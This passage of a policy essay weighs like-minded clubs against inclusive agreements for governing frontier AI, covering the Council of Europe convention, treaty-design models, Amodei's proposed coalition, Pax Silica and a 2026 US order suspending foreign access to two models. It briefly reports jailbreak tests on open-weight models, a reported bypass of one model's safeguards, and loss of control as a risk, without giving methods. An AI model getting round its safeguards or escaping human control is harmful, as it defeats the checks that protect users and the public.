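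A host that prefers like-minded clubs can take some encouragement from this. The democracies wrote the text they wanted, and China and Russia endorsed it within weeks despite being excluded from the drafting. But the case can't show that a rival would accept a club's text with duties that somebody could check. It also dates from 2019, before the United States restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China and China began to promote its own governance initiative. The Hiroshima Process has since had to recruit supporters outside the G7 mostly one country at a time.

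### A treaty that outsiders can join

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the EU, has gone furthest towards binding rules. Its convention on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law took two years to draft. The 46 members, the EU and eleven other states, including the United States and the Vatican, took part, according to TRT World's *Council of Europe adopts first global treaty on Artificial Intelligence*. Irish Tech News reported that Britain, the EU, Israel and the United States were among the first to sign in September 2024. Canada and Japan followed in February 2025. When Albania signed on 15 June 2026, the Council of Europe (2026) put the total at 21 signatories.

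Signing only declares an intention to join, and ratification has been slow. The treaty needs five ratifications, at least three of them from Council members, and takes effect about three months after the fifth, according to BABL AI's *Council of Europe Opens Historic AI and Human Rights Treaty for Signatures*. The EU ratified in May 2026 (Council of Europe, 2026), apparently the first party to do so, but it is not a Council member and does not count towards the three. The treaty is probably not in force as of December 2026, since that would have required four more ratifications by the end of August.

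The eleven non-members that helped draft the convention could sign it straight away. Uruguay, for example, signed in September 2025. Other non-members have to wait until the treaty is in force and then need an invitation, which requires the consent of every party, so China could not join if a single party objected. BABL AI, a firm that audits AI systems, describes the convention as open to any country in the world, which is true only in this limited sense.

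The convention also leaves out much of what a host worried about frontier AI would want covered. It does not apply to national defence, and parties need not apply it to activities that protect their national security. It also mostly excludes research and development on systems not yet available for use, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. This exclusion matters because companies use some of the most capable models internally before release. Each party can either apply the treaty's obligations directly to private companies or take "other appropriate measures". Ukraine chose the second option when it signed, according to the Dutch Treaty Database.

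### A network of government testing bodies

The international network of AI safety institutes is a much smaller club and focuses more on technical work than on rules. Its members are government bodies that test advanced models or study how to test them. It held its first meeting in San Francisco in November 2024, without China. The ten founding members came from Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States.

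This list nearly matches the group that endorsed the closed session on safety testing at Bletchley. Germany and Italy are missing, although the EU represents them, and Kenya is new. Capacity matters as well as shared values, since a government without a testing body has little to contribute, but a lack of capacity can't explain China's absence.

In December 2025 the network became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as coordinator and the same ten members. The new name drops the word "safety", as the American institute had done with its own name in June. Members run joint tests and compare their methods, but they are not required to test any particular model or act on what they find.

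### Who keeps the work going

These processes all began with governments that shared values, but each applied that requirement differently. The G7 and the OECD applied it mainly to the drafting, then welcomed support from almost anyone. The Council of Europe let a few outsiders help with the drafting and gave the parties to its treaty a veto over countries that want to join later. The testing network has stayed closest to its original membership, probably because its members exchange information about dangerous capabilities, and such information is harder to share widely than a list of principles.

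These clubs also need someone to do the routine work. The G7 has no permanent staff, and its presidency has passed from Japan to Italy, Canada and France since the Hiroshima Process began. A new president can easily lose interest in its predecessor's project. The Hiroshima Process has survived partly because the OECD runs the questionnaire and publishes the reports, while Japan organises the Friends Group. The Council of Europe has its own secretariat. The testing network relies on Britain and on the budgets of its members' institutes, so it is more vulnerable if one of the larger members loses interest.

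Almost all the duties are voluntary. The exception is the convention, which has also taken the longest to get going. Its obligations are probably still not in force, more than two years after the Council adopted it.

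## Whether smaller groups make stronger commitments

The main argument for a like-minded club is that every extra member weakens the agreement. If all members must consent, the least willing government decides how strict the rules can be, so a host who wants strict rules should leave that government out. Political scientists and economists have studied this trade-off between breadth and depth since the 1990s, mostly in trade, arms control and pollution, but they disagree about when it exists.

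### What good compliance can hide

The definition of depth as a change in behaviour comes from *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?* by Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996). They were responding to scholars who had found that governments keep most of their treaties without any threat of punishment and concluded that enforcement matters little.

Downs and colleagues accepted the finding but rejected the conclusion, because governments choose which treaties to make. They imagine a school board member who wants to know whether cutting rehearsals by 75% has hurt her district's orchestras. She counts the mistakes at fifteen concerts there and fifteen in a district that made no cuts. She finds few in either and decides that rehearsals are a waste of money, but her orchestras may have switched to easier music.

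Governments can do the same by signing treaties that require little of them. The first SALT agreement froze American and Soviet land-based missile launchers at roughly their existing numbers, and SALT II allowed the total number of nuclear weapons to grow by 50 to 70%. Most of the cuts in ozone-depleting chemicals associated with the Montreal Protocol came before states ratified it. One exception is the START treaty, which cut warheads by about 40% with no provision for punishing a breach. Downs and colleagues were unsure how to count it, since the Soviet Union, whose plans would have been the baseline, no longer existed.

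They attribute the rarity of deep treaties to the temptation to cheat. In their model, two countries each have tariffs of 100%. Both gain if both cut tariffs, but each gains more if it cheats while the other keeps its word. The threat of two rounds of retaliation is enough to keep both honest if the cut is 5%, but even a threat of permanent retaliation cannot sustain a cut of more than about 37%. These figures depend on the model's assumptions, but the general point is that deeper agreements need heavier punishments.

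Downs and colleagues discuss membership only at the end of their paper. A group could admit only states that will rarely need to break its rules, and those states could then set a higher standard and enforce it. This might explain why many deep agreements have few members. But when Downs and colleagues ask whether governments have to choose between depth and breadth, they answer, "We do not know," so a host who cites the paper as a reason to leave China out is relying on a conjecture.

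### Why countries stay out of large agreements

Large agreements can fail even if every country is equally keen on the goal. Barrett (1994), in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, started from the fact that no third party can force a state to keep a treaty. A treaty therefore lasts only if no member would rather leave. The FAO, the UN's food and agriculture agency, has published an explanation of a simple version of his model, in which each country decides how much pollution to cut:

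net benefit = wQ − cq²/2

Here q is the country's own cut, Q is the total cut by all countries, w is the value to the country of each unit of Q, and c determines how fast the country's costs rise as it cuts more. A country acting alone considers only its own benefit and cuts w/c. Treaty members also count the benefits to one another, so each member of a treaty of n countries cuts n times as much.

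With ten identical countries, w = 10 and c = 0.25, the results are:

| Countries in the treaty | Cut by each member | Net benefit to each member | Net benefit to each outsider |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 3,800 |
| 2 | 80 | 4,000 | 4,600 |
| 3 | 120 | 4,600 | 6,200 |
| 4 | 160 | 5,600 | 8,600 |
| 10 | 400 | 20,000 | – |

When a treaty has two members, an outsider gets 4,600 and would get the same by joining, so it may as well join. An outsider to a three-member treaty gets 6,200 but would get only 5,600 as the fourth member, so it stays out. The treaty therefore settles at three members and achieves about 12% of the possible gain from full cooperation among all ten.

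In another version of the model, many countries sign, but only when full cooperation would gain them very little. Barrett concluded that such agreements can achieve little when many countries share the resource.

In a later model, presented in *A dynamic analysis of international environmental agreements under partial cooperation*, a small group can grow into a large one when its members promise to cooperate only in part. But there is still a trade-off, because the broad agreements are shallow and don't last as long as the narrow ones.

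Barrett's result supports clubs less than it first appears to. In the simple version of the model, each member cuts more as the treaty grows, from 120 in a treaty of three to 400 in a treaty of ten, so members have no reason to keep a willing country out. The group stays small because other countries prefer to benefit from its efforts without joining.

The difficulty also depends on how many countries share the problem, and few countries build frontier AI. If only two or three countries share it, all of them sign in this version of the model. Since the United States and China release most of the notable models, Barrett's reasoning points towards a small agreement that includes both. The only reason it gives to prefer countries with shared values is that the model assumes members will pursue their joint benefit, which is a lot to expect of rivals.

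### Whether everyone has to follow the same rule

Gilligan (2004), in *Is There a Broader-Deeper Trade-off in International Multilateral Agreements?*, argued that the trade-off between broad membership and deep commitments comes from assuming that all members must adopt the same policy. Suppose eleven states, ranked from strictest to laxest, vote on a single pollution limit. The sixth state, in the middle, gets its preferred limit. If the five strictest states form their own group, the third gets its preferred limit, which is tighter.

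But many treaties let members make different commitments. The Kyoto Protocol, for example, set different limits on members' greenhouse gas emissions. A reluctant state can then accept a small cut while the others make large ones. It doesn't want the others to relax their limits, because it benefits from their cuts.

Gilligan illustrates this with five states bargaining over pollution. Without a treaty, four of them would emit 1 unit each and the fifth would emit 2, for a total of 6. A treaty among all five reduces the total to about 2.2. If the first four could somehow commit to leaving the fifth out, the total would be about 3.5. Some of the difference arises because the fifth state would still emit 2 units. But the other four would also cut less, emitting about 1.5 units between them instead of 0.8. They are willing to make larger cuts when they get the fifth state's cut in return.

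The model assumes that no treaty takes effect until every invited state accepts it, so a state can't refuse and still benefit from a treaty among the rest. Gilligan admits that real treaties rarely work like this. In his own example, the fifth state would be better off outside, which is the problem Barrett describes. The model is therefore more useful for predicting how the terms change when a reluctant state joins than whether it will join.

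The historical cases fit the argument reasonably well. The countries that founded the GATT, the postwar agreement on tariffs, invited many others to join, and early members included very protectionist countries such as India. Gilligan found no sign that anyone worried that broad membership would weaken the agreement. The European monetary union did need a single policy, and governments set strict entry conditions and discussed letting a "hard core" of countries go first.

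Thompson and Verdier point out in *Multilateralism, Bilateralism and Regime Design* that offering every state the same agreement wastes incentives, because states have different compliance costs, but that tailoring an agreement to each state multiplies the work of negotiating.

Some AI rules need to be identical across countries. Two governments can compare test results only if they use compatible methods, and a common label for AI-generated content must be the same in each participating country. Other rules can vary within the same agreement. One country could require tests before every release, while another could require them only for its largest models.

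The trade-off between breadth and depth may also depend on the stage of cooperation. Chacha and Nussipov, in *The breadth-depth trade-off and varieties of preferential trade agreements*, argue that it is present in initial trade agreements, because large groups start with more varied preferences, and expect it to be absent from follow-up agreements. Most international texts on AI are first attempts, so if the pattern carries over from trade, including more countries should weaken commitments most at this stage.

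### An invented example with five states

The numbers in this example are invented. Five states are negotiating over how strictly to regulate frontier AI, on a scale from 0 (no rules) to 10.

| State | Strictest rules it will accept | Share of frontier development |
|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 40% |
| B | 8 | 10% |
| C | 6 | 10% |
| D | 2 | 30% |
| E | 2 | 10% |

A simple way to score an agreement is to multiply the strictness of its rules by the share of development they cover. If members must all agree on one common rule, A, B and C can agree on a strictness of 6, so their club scores 0.6 × 6 = 3.6. All five can agree only on 2, so the wide agreement scores 1.0 × 2 = 2.0. The club scores higher even though it leaves out 40% of development, but this depends on D and E being very reluctant. If they would accept 4, the wide agreement would score 4.0 and beat the club.

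If each state instead commits at its own level, the total for all five is (0.4 × 8) + (0.1 × 8) + (0.1 × 6) + (0.3 × 2) + (0.1 × 2) = 5.4. This is Gilligan's point in its simplest form. D and E add a little, and including them takes nothing away from the total because A, B and C keep their stricter rules.

The club's advantage can also disappear if one member's willingness to accept strict rules depends on whether an outsider is bound. Suppose A fears falling behind D and will accept a strictness of no more than 1 unless D is bound too. The common rule for A, B and C then falls to 1, and the club yields 0.6 × 1 = 0.6. The wide agreement still yields 2.0 because it includes D. The club would do better only if A accepted rules stricter than about 3.3 with D outside.

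A's condition resembles a concern officials raised at a February 2026 summit on military AI in A Coruña, Spain. According to Gamereactor's *United States and China refuse to sign international military AI declaration*, which cites Reuters, they feared that limiting themselves would leave them behind less constrained rivals. Only 35 of more than 80 participating countries endorsed the summit's non-binding principles. The United States and China both took part but did not endorse them. Having a rival at the meeting is therefore not enough for a state like A, which needs the rival to be bound.

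This measure counts strict rules even when states would have followed them anyway, so it does not capture depth. Suppose A, B and C already apply rules at level 5, while D and E have none. A club agreement at level 6 raises A, B and C by one point, which adds 0.6 × 1 = 0.6. A wide agreement at level 2 changes nothing for A, B and C, who can keep their stricter rules, but it raises D and E from 0 to 2, which adds 0.4 × 2 = 0.8. The wide agreement therefore changes more, even though its text is less strict.

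### Four AI texts compared

Real agreements are harder to compare. Bernauer, Kalbhenn and colleagues (2013), in *Is there a "Depth versus Participation" dilemma in international cooperation?*, consider the usual dilemma too simple because depth has several dimensions. An agreement can require a lot in one respect and little in another.

Each text below therefore gets a separate score for each of four features, with 0 for no provision, 1 for a limited one and 2 for a clear one. The scores are rough judgements of what each text contains, and a reasonable reader might change several of them by a point. The inclusive texts are the Bletchley Declaration and the New Delhi Declaration of February 2026, the latest from the summit series that began at Bletchley. The club texts are the G7's Hiroshima code and the Council of Europe's convention.

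| Text | Binding | Precise duties | Reporting | Consequences of breach | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| New Delhi Declaration | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Hiroshima code | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| Council of Europe convention | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 6 |

**Binding force.** Only the convention creates legal obligations, and only for states that ratify it.

The Hiroshima code is the most precise, since it names the dangers that developers should test for. The convention mostly sets out results that its parties must achieve and leaves the methods to them. In the Bletchley text, published by the UK Government, frontier developers have a "particularly strong responsibility" for safety, and the signatories "encourage" them to be open about how they plan to measure and reduce dangerous capabilities, which at least identifies who should act and on what. The New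 Delhi text, published by India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026), covers seven subjects. Under each one, the signatories recognise or "take note of" some voluntary charter, platform or set of principles, and it is hard to see how a government could break such a promise.

Each party to the convention must report to a conference of all the parties within two years of joining, and periodically after that. Companies can report on how they apply the Hiroshima code, but the governments that wrote it do not report on themselves. Neither summit declaration has a reporting system. The expert report commissioned at Bletchley covers the technology, not what the signatories do.

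None of the four texts sets a penalty for a state that breaks its commitments. The convention gets one point for consequences because it requires remedies for people whose rights AI systems violate and directs states to settle disputes by negotiation or other peaceful means. The encyclopaedia article *Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* also lists the convention's chapters on risk management and oversight.

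The clubs made stronger commitments in writing. *A Deepening/Widening Tradeoff?*, a study of the GATT and its successor, the World Trade Organization, distinguishes how deep an agreement is in writing from how deep it is in members' behavior. That distinction matters for the convention, whose score of 6 describes obligations that probably do not yet bind anybody. The Hiroshima code is already in use, but companies can ignore it.

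### Membership or prior willingness

A club's members may agree to a strict text that commits them to do more than they had planned, because the reluctant states are absent and the members can rely on one another. But a strict text may also just record what they were going to do anyway, in which case the commitments have no depth.

Much of the evidence points to the second. When the EU ratified the convention, it declared that it would apply the obligations to private companies through its AI Act, which it had adopted in June 2024, before signing the convention. Ratification may make the law harder to repeal, but it was not the reason for the law. The Hiroshima code also followed what one G7 member was already doing. The Carnegie Endowment notes that the Biden administration had secured voluntary safeguards, including security testing, from seven leading AI companies in July 2023. Three months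 later the G7 published its own voluntary code, which begins with testing.

The convention also shows the limits of letting states choose their own level of commitment. This flexibility prevents reluctant members from weakening the rules for everyone else. Norway declared that it would apply the treaty's obligations directly to private companies, according to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*, and Ukraine's choice of looser measures did not force Norway to do less. But in Gilligan's model states do more because they get something in return, whereas here each party can choose whatever suits it, so flexibility gives none of them a reason to go further.

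American policy is a useful check because the same country's willingness to commit changed over time. The United States signed the convention in September 2024 but has not ratified it. In 2025 it refused to sign the declaration of the Paris AI summit. At the New Delhi summit a year later, the head of its delegation, Michael Kratsios, said, "We totally reject global governance of AI," according to Free Malaysia Today's *Global summit calls for secure, trustworthy, robust AI* (2026). The United States then endorsed the New Delhi declaration anyway.

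Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, took the American signature as a sign that the text suited AI companies and would not meaningfully protect the public. But the computer scientist Stuart Russell called the commitments "not completely inconsequential" and urged countries to build binding commitments on them. Kak's explanation fits the text better, since a government that rejects global governance gives up nothing by taking note of voluntary platforms. The change in American willingness would affect a club just as much, because a G7 agreement that needs American consent can be no stricter than Washington allows.

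Shared values don't reliably predict willingness to accept binding rules either. By August 2023 China had binding rules for companies offering generative AI, and the EU was preparing its AI Act, while the United States relied mostly on voluntary commitments. The Hiroshima Process, which left China out, therefore still included the major power most reluctant to regulate its own companies by law. China might still have rejected a strict international text. The Carnegie Endowment describes the main aim of China's rules as controlling information, and a government that regulates its own companies may refuse to let foreigners check the results.

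The two summits of February 2026 suggest that how a host seeks agreement matters as well as whom it invites. Both were open to rivals. India's government held back the New Delhi Declaration for a day to get more signatures, and now lists 90 countries as signatories, including the United States, China and Russia, as well as the EU and a UN agricultural fund. The text in A Coruña dealt with human responsibility for AI weapons and clear chains of command. Most participants did not endorse it, so the 35 that did formed a smaller group, though nobody had excluded the rest. The contrast proves little on its own, because the subjects were different and states are more guarded about their armed forces than about training courses. But it fits the theory that a host who needs everyone to sign gets the text that the least willing guest will accept, and may get a little more by doing without some signatures.

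Members' prior willingness can't explain everything that clubs achieve. Bletchley is the best comparison, because the same host produced two texts in the same week. All 28 countries signed the general declaration, while only the allies endorsed the statement on testing models before and after release. That statement was also voluntary, and the UK Government recorded only that the participants "recognised the importance" of working together, but it described a specific activity that the declaration did not. The absent countries might have accepted the same terms. But governments are reluctant to share such test results with a rival, so who belongs to a club affects what its members will do on testing.

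Common interests can have a similar effect without shared values. In November 2026 the United States and nine partners signed a declaration on protecting AI supply chains and promised to cooperate against the theft and smuggling of sensitive technology, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026). The partners included Britain and Japan, but also Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, which are monarchies. The American government was willing to cooperate because the declaration supported a policy it already had.

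Downs and colleagues thought that members of a small group might be able to enforce stricter rules on one another, but clubs have not yet made much use of this advantage. The Hiroshima Process and the testing network both remain voluntary. If Downs and colleagues are right about enforcement, these clubs will find it hard to make much stronger commitments until members lose something by breaking them.

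## How clubs deal with countries outside them

Even a club that punished members for breaking its rules could not enforce those rules on countries that never joined. If one of those countries releases a model that helps people make biological weapons, the members are in danger too, however strict their own rules are. Outsiders also make strict rules harder to agree on, because members may refuse burdensome limits while a competitor accepts none.

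Chinese open-weight models are the main example today. Anyone can download an open-weight model, run it on their own computers and remove its safeguards, so foreign governments can do little about it after release. *2028* (2026), a policy paper by the American developer Anthropic, reports that only 3 of 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety evaluations as of 2025. It also cites a test by the American government's AI testing centre that used a common technique for getting round safeguards. A DeepSeek model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for American models. Anthropic competes with these laboratories and wants tighter limits on their chips, so it has a motive to pick unflattering figures, but the gap in the test is very large.

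The effect on members' own rules is visible in the United States. In June 2026 Trump signed an order asking developers to submit their most advanced models for government review before release. In August the White House told American companies that Chinese open-weight models would be exempt, according to The Straits Times' *China’s open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say*. The exemption covers all open models and is probably meant to help the United States compete with China, according to The Standard's *Trump admin to review 'closed' AI models before release*. At about the same time, Trump told reporters he did not want restrictions to leave the country "second to China". State A in the invented five-state example held back for the same reason.

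A lead over China might make a club's members less afraid of regulating their own companies, but it would not make Chinese models safer. A club therefore needs a way to influence what outsiders do, or at least what they can build.

### The comparison with nuclear safeguards

In *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies*, Jordan Ryan (2026) argues that a club is the wrong kind of institution for governing AI internationally. He is responding to a proposal by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, for democracies to govern AI together and keep advanced chips from their adversaries. Ryan agrees with Amodei about the size of the risks and the need for binding rules at home. But he argues that a weapon designed with an AI model, or an AI system that escaped human control, would threaten people whether or not their countries belonged to the club. Checking whether anyone is building such a system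 requires access to wherever it might be built, and a club has access only to its own members.

His alternative comes from nuclear arms control. The Non-Proliferation Treaty and the inspections of the International Atomic Energy Agency "were designed for rivals as well as friends", and he wants the United Nations to begin similar work on frontier AI before the next large advance in capability.

Ryan also gives the best reply to his own argument when he points out that inspection among rivals has often failed. Governments spent a decade negotiating a way to verify compliance with the Biological Weapons Convention, but the talks collapsed in 2001 when the United States rejected the draft. Ryan concludes that governments should start designing verification for AI early, because it will be difficult.

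The nuclear comparison supports him less than he suggests. The Non-Proliferation Treaty requires inspections only in states without nuclear weapons, so it never obliged the United States or the Soviet Union to open its arsenal to inspectors. An AI equivalent would have to require inspections in the two leading powers. A better precedent is the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, under which the United States and the Soviet Union inspected each other's bases. But trained models would be harder to count than missiles, because they are files that someone can copy.

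The United States walked away in 2001, and a club of democracies would have needed its consent too, so that year's failure is not a simple argument for clubs either.

### Benefits for members and penalties for outsiders

A club can try to influence outsiders by putting them at a disadvantage if they don't join. This depends on club goods, which are benefits that members share and can deny to outsiders. The economist James Buchanan set out the theory in 1965. The Fraser Institute's *Clubs and Externalities* (2023) explains it with the example of a swimming pool. Each new member lowers the cost to the others until the pool becomes crowded, so the club has to choose the pool's size and the number of members together.

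Safety from dangerous AI is not a club good. If members stop releasing dangerous models, outsiders are safer too, even if they contribute nothing. So the club has to offer some other benefit that it can withhold from outsiders.

Some of the benefits a club could offer its members are harder to share than others. While advanced chips are scarce, each chip one member buys is unavailable to the rest, which gives existing members a reason to keep the club small. Many countries can use the same model at once, although each user takes up some computing power. Any number of countries can use the same method for testing models without limiting one another's use. A club that mainly offers chips may therefore want fewer members than one that mainly offers access to models.

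### Nordhaus's climate club

The best-known plan for using a club to bring in reluctant countries concerns the climate. *Climate Clubs* (Nordhaus, 2015) lists four conditions for a successful club. Its members must have something worth sharing, each must gain more than it contributes, they must be able to exclude or penalise outsiders with little harm to themselves, and no member should want to leave.

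Nordhaus reached much the same result as Barrett for clubs that don't penalize non-members, and for the same reason. In his calculation, ten identical countries form five separate pairs, and the average carbon price is only a fifth of the efficient level.

In Nordhaus's club, each member promises policies that produce a minimum carbon price, for example $25 per ton of carbon dioxide, and may use a tax, a trading scheme or both. The members charge the same percentage tariff on all imports from countries outside the club. In his simulations, a fairly low tariff brought about high participation as long as the carbon price was no more than $50 per ton.

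The tariff works because it applies to trade in general, which is unrelated to how much a country benefits from a cleaner atmosphere. Nordhaus calls this an external penalty. In the model by Downs and colleagues, the penalty is internal, because a country punishes a broken promise on tariffs by raising its own tariffs. Nordhaus notes Barrett's finding that the few treaties that greatly increased countries' efforts on a global problem also relied on external penalties. The club's growth can also reinforce itself, because each new member adds its market to the area behind the tariff and makes staying outside more expensive.

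The condition for joining can be written as

B + P > C

A country joins a club when the value of the benefits that only members receive (B), plus the penalty it avoids by joining (P), exceeds the cost of complying with the rules (C). B excludes the general benefit of a safer climate, or of safer AI, because outsiders get it too.

Nordhaus described his club as an idealised plan that would never exist in its pure form. Applying it to AI adds a difficulty, because other governments can observe a carbon price fairly easily, while compliance with a rule about dangerous models depends on what happens inside a company's data centre. If members had no way to check, an outsider could join, collect the benefits and carry on as before. Even a club with strong penalties therefore has to answer Ryan's question about verification.

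### Amodei's coalition of democracies

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June 2026, Amodei proposes domestic rules that would require independent tests of the most powerful models for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. Governments could block a model that failed. He wants democracies to coordinate these rules and "lock down the supply chain" for AI by sharing it among themselves and denying it to others.

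Members would trade chips and chipmaking equipment freely with one another and work together to keep both from adversaries. They would help defend one another, both using AI and guarding against threats from it, and make it easier for one another to adopt useful applications such as new medicines. In return, they would have to follow the safety rules and reject the use of AI for repression. The coalition would begin with democracies and later admit less similar countries that accepted its standards, ideally until the whole world belonged. Amodei returned to this sequence, from democratic to global coordination, in September.

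The plan would admit countries in stages and penalize those that stay outside, and Amodei says the disadvantages of staying outside should be clear. Anthropic has a commercial stake in this plan, because chip controls hold back its Chinese competitors and the coalition's members would be likely customers for its models. But Amodei is also asking for governments to have the power to block Anthropic's own products, so the proposal is not simply self-interested.

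The joining condition helps show which countries the plan could persuade to join. A state such as India, which wants chips and has no leading developer to protect, might find that the benefits easily justify complying. For China, compliance would include changing how the Communist Party uses technology to control the population, and it is hard to imagine any supply of chips persuading the Party to do that. Amodei seems to expect this, since he says that even without universal membership the coalition would put democracies in the best position to "contain and outcompete" repressive governments.

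The plan for the main rival, then, is to keep it behind. Anthropic argued in May that tighter controls could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months in frontier capabilities. It also argued that a close race would push companies to release models without proper testing and make governments reluctant to regulate, and that safety talks with China would go better from a position of strength. A long lead could well reduce the pressure on members, but it does less about the danger from outside, because a laboratory two years behind still reaches a dangerous capability two years later.

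The two purposes conflict in another way. Nordhaus's tariff works as an incentive because it disappears once a country complies. But if the chip controls exist to preserve a lead, lifting them in return for good behaviour would give up that lead. For the controls to work as an incentive, Beijing would have to believe that the coalition would lift them anyway, and the May paper gives it little reason to.

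### Pax Silica

The existing group closest to such a coalition is Pax Silica, which the United States launched in December 2025 to secure the supply chains behind AI, from minerals and energy to chips. It started with seven countries: the United States, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel. By August 2026 its declaration had 25 signatories, and 35 countries had signed a separate statement on AI opportunity, according to ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica’s Evolution* (2026).

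Pax Silica does not require its members to share political values. Qatar and the United Arab Emirates joined within days of each other in January 2026. Jacob Helberg, the American under-secretary of state in charge of the initiative, called it a "coalition of capabilities", according to The National's *UAE joins US-led Pax Silica initiative in a boost to AI goals* (2026). ABC Color's *La alianza de EE.UU. para suministros de IA frente a China crece* (2026) reports that he has also said the United States needed something more agile than the G7 or the G20.

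Members expect practical benefits. The Emirati minister who signed for his country mentioned access to technology that many countries don't have and faster approval for investments in the United States. The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026) reports that in June 2026 Helberg announced "Pax Pass", a scheme to speed up members' shipments of AI-related goods through Panama.

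Members' obligations in return are less clear. In June ABC Color wrote that the initiative so far rested on declarations of principle. The November supply-chain declaration by the United States and nine partners goes a little further. It defines the technologies and infrastructure to protect and plans five working groups. Its text, in Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026), refers to cooperation in enforcing "our respective policies", so each government keeps its own export rules. Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands and the European Commission were expected to sign a week later, according to Anews' *US, 9 partners sign agreement to secure AI supply chains* (2026).

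Pax Silica meets Nordhaus's four conditions only in part:

| Nordhaus's condition | Pax Silica so far |
|---|---|
| Something worth sharing | Yes: supplies, investment, faster shipping |
| Each member gains more than it pays | Probably, since members pay very little |
| Cheap to exclude or penalise outsiders | Doubtful: export controls also hurt members' companies |
| Nobody wants to leave | Membership has grown, but the group has not yet asked much of anyone |

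The Carnegie Endowment notes that some observers call Pax Silica a club whose insiders could enforce chokepoints in the chip supply chain. The Netherlands shows why enforcement would be difficult. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, and China is a vital market for it. When the Dutch trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, went to Washington in June 2026 to join Pax Silica, he also lobbied against the MATCH Act, a bill that would let the United States restrict what ASML sells and services in China. IO+'s *Netherlands joins Pax Silica amid ASML export control row* (2026) reports that the Dutch government believes the bill infringes its autonomy. Amodei calls the bill a good first step. The Netherlands, a member of Pax Silica, therefore opposes a penalty that the proposed coalition would depend on, because Dutch industry would bear much of the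 cost.

Pax Silica also has no rules on the safety of models. When the 35 countries signed their statement, Helberg said governments should see AI mainly as an opportunity and should not approach it "primarily through the lens of restriction". The G7's Hiroshima Process has a detailed safety code but nothing to withhold from those who ignore it. Amodei's coalition would combine a safety code with benefits it could withhold, as Pax Silica can, but the government with the most to offer has so far shown little interest in making safety a condition of its offers.

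### The access order of June 2026

In June 2026 the United States cut off foreign access, including for its allies, to two of the most capable AI models in the world, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic had released both on 9 June. They share the same underlying system, but Fable had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos had fewer and was only for selected organisations that use it to find and repair software flaws. About 150 organisations in more than fifteen countries already had access to Mythos, in sectors such as energy, water and health, according to the French technology site Clubic. The countries included France, Germany, Japan, India and South Korea.

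On 12 June, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend access to both models for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including the company's own staff. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched the models off for everyone. The department's letter cited national security without giving details. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic said it understood the concern to be a way of getting round Fable's safeguards, and it considered this bypass minor. It later said that researchers at Amazon had found the method and that several weaker models could identify the same flaws.

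The order applied to friends and rivals alike, so Britain, Japan and the other founders of Pax Silica also lost access. Britain's AI Security Institute had helped to test Fable's safeguards before the launch. According to Clubic, Keir Starmer, then prime minister, asked Washington to exempt Britain, but it refused.

The G7 leaders met at Evian in France three days after the order. At the opening dinner, delegates and Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, discussed a scheme to give a limited number of "trusted partners" access to American frontier models. Diplomats told Rose, Rinke and Payne (*G7 leaders discuss ‘trusted partners’ access for cutting-edge US AI models*, 2026) that the partners could be countries or companies. In effect, the delegates were asking to make access a club good. This would have been better than the ban, which treated members like outsiders.

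Emmanuel Macron told the meeting that the American companies would suffer too if Washington could cut off access overnight, because nobody would buy American AI if they feared losing it at any moment, according to Japan Today. Narendra Modi, a guest at the summit, shared the worry and said that democracies needed unrestricted access to advanced models to protect their critical infrastructure. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, stressed common interests instead. She said that the two sides used each other's technology and that their financial systems were connected, according to The Straits Times' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI*.

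At a closed lunch on 17 June, Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also called for a US-led coalition to shape international rules for AI, according to *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition* (Constantin, 2026). Sam Altman of OpenAI told the leaders that governments should not leave the rules to laboratories like his.

The summit ended without an agreement on trusted partners. In a joint statement, the leaders promised closer coordination and asked officials to study how frontier AI might affect financial stability, productivity and jobs. Clubic wrote that even if the scheme went ahead, Washington would define trusted-partner status and could revoke it without anyone else's agreement.

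Anthropic and the American government negotiated the return of access. On 26 June Washington let the company restore Mythos for a group of American organisations, which numbered more than 100 according to *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). Washington lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable returned for users around the world the next day. Anthropic said in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it had trained a new filter that blocked the reported method in over 99% of cases. It promised the American government early access to important new models, help with testing them and quick reports of serious attempts to misuse them. It was still discussing with Washington when foreign organisations would get Mythos back. In early July the European Commission was still hoping for access to it.

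For about two and a half weeks, every foreign country was shut out of both models, whatever groups it belonged to. Fable then went back on sale worldwide, regardless of membership. Belonging to a club made no difference in either period, so outsiders were given no reason to join one. The order was a hurried security measure, and Washington may not have meant it as a signal to allies, but a country deciding whether to rely on American models will look more at what happened than at what Washington intended.

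### How reliable the benefits are

Two things can weaken the incentive to join an American-led club. Washington may withdraw the benefits, and countries may find a good enough substitute elsewhere. The joining condition can take account of both. Let r be the chance that the leading member cuts off access, and A the value of the best alternative, which is available to members and outsiders alike. A member receives B most of the time and falls back on A when access ends, while an outsider has A throughout. The advantage of membership is therefore (1 − r)(B − A), and the condition becomes

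(1 − r)(B − A) + P > C

With invented values of B = 10, P = 4 and C = 11, the results are:

| Situation | r | A | Left side | Joins? |
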